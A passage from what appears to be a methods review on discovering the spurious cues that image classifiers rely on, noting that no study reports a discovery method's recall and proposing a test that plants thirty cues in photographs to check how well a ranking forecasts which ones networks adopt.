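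Searching through a model's errors can't reveal a cue that causes no errors in the test data. For example, if every waterbird in the test set is on water, relying on the background doesn't cause errors on waterbirds. *GH-ESD* (2025) acknowledges this dependence on the evaluation data and adds that automatically generated hypotheses about failures may be incomplete, since the range of possible failures is open-ended.

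### The missing recall figures

None of these studies reports a discovery method's recall, the share of all the cues a system relies on that the method finds. An evaluator would most like to know this figure, which would replace the 0.7 in the invented example. Konforti and colleagues come closest with a score that falls when the method misses a known group. The score doesn't cover other groups, which they judged by looking at examples.

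Recall is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the cues a real system uses. *HiBug2* (2025) found no standard way to evaluate these methods and notes that different people may describe the same group of images very differently. It also reports that fixing one error slice improved performance on overlapping ones, so the number of slices isn't the number of separate faults. Planting faults doesn't fully solve this. One benchmark has 886 trained networks with error slices created by its designers, but *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) found that the networks did better than average on several of those slices.

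No measured value corresponds to the 0.8 in the example either. None of these studies ranked a long list of cues, chose the scoring method using only some of them, and then checked the forecasts on the rest. The reinforcement-learning experiments of Cruz and colleagues come closest, since they applied an existing score to new cues under a new kind of training, but they used only six pairs.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) divides spurious correlations by type, fine-tunes models that handle both images and text on some types, and tests them on types they haven't seen. The paper has a different purpose, but researchers could test a ranking in the same way. They could plant 30 cues of different kinds in a set of photographs, choose a scoring method using ten of the cues, and publish its ranking of the other twenty before training any networks on them. They could then run all twenty conflict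 tests to see how often an adopted cue had ranked in the top three.
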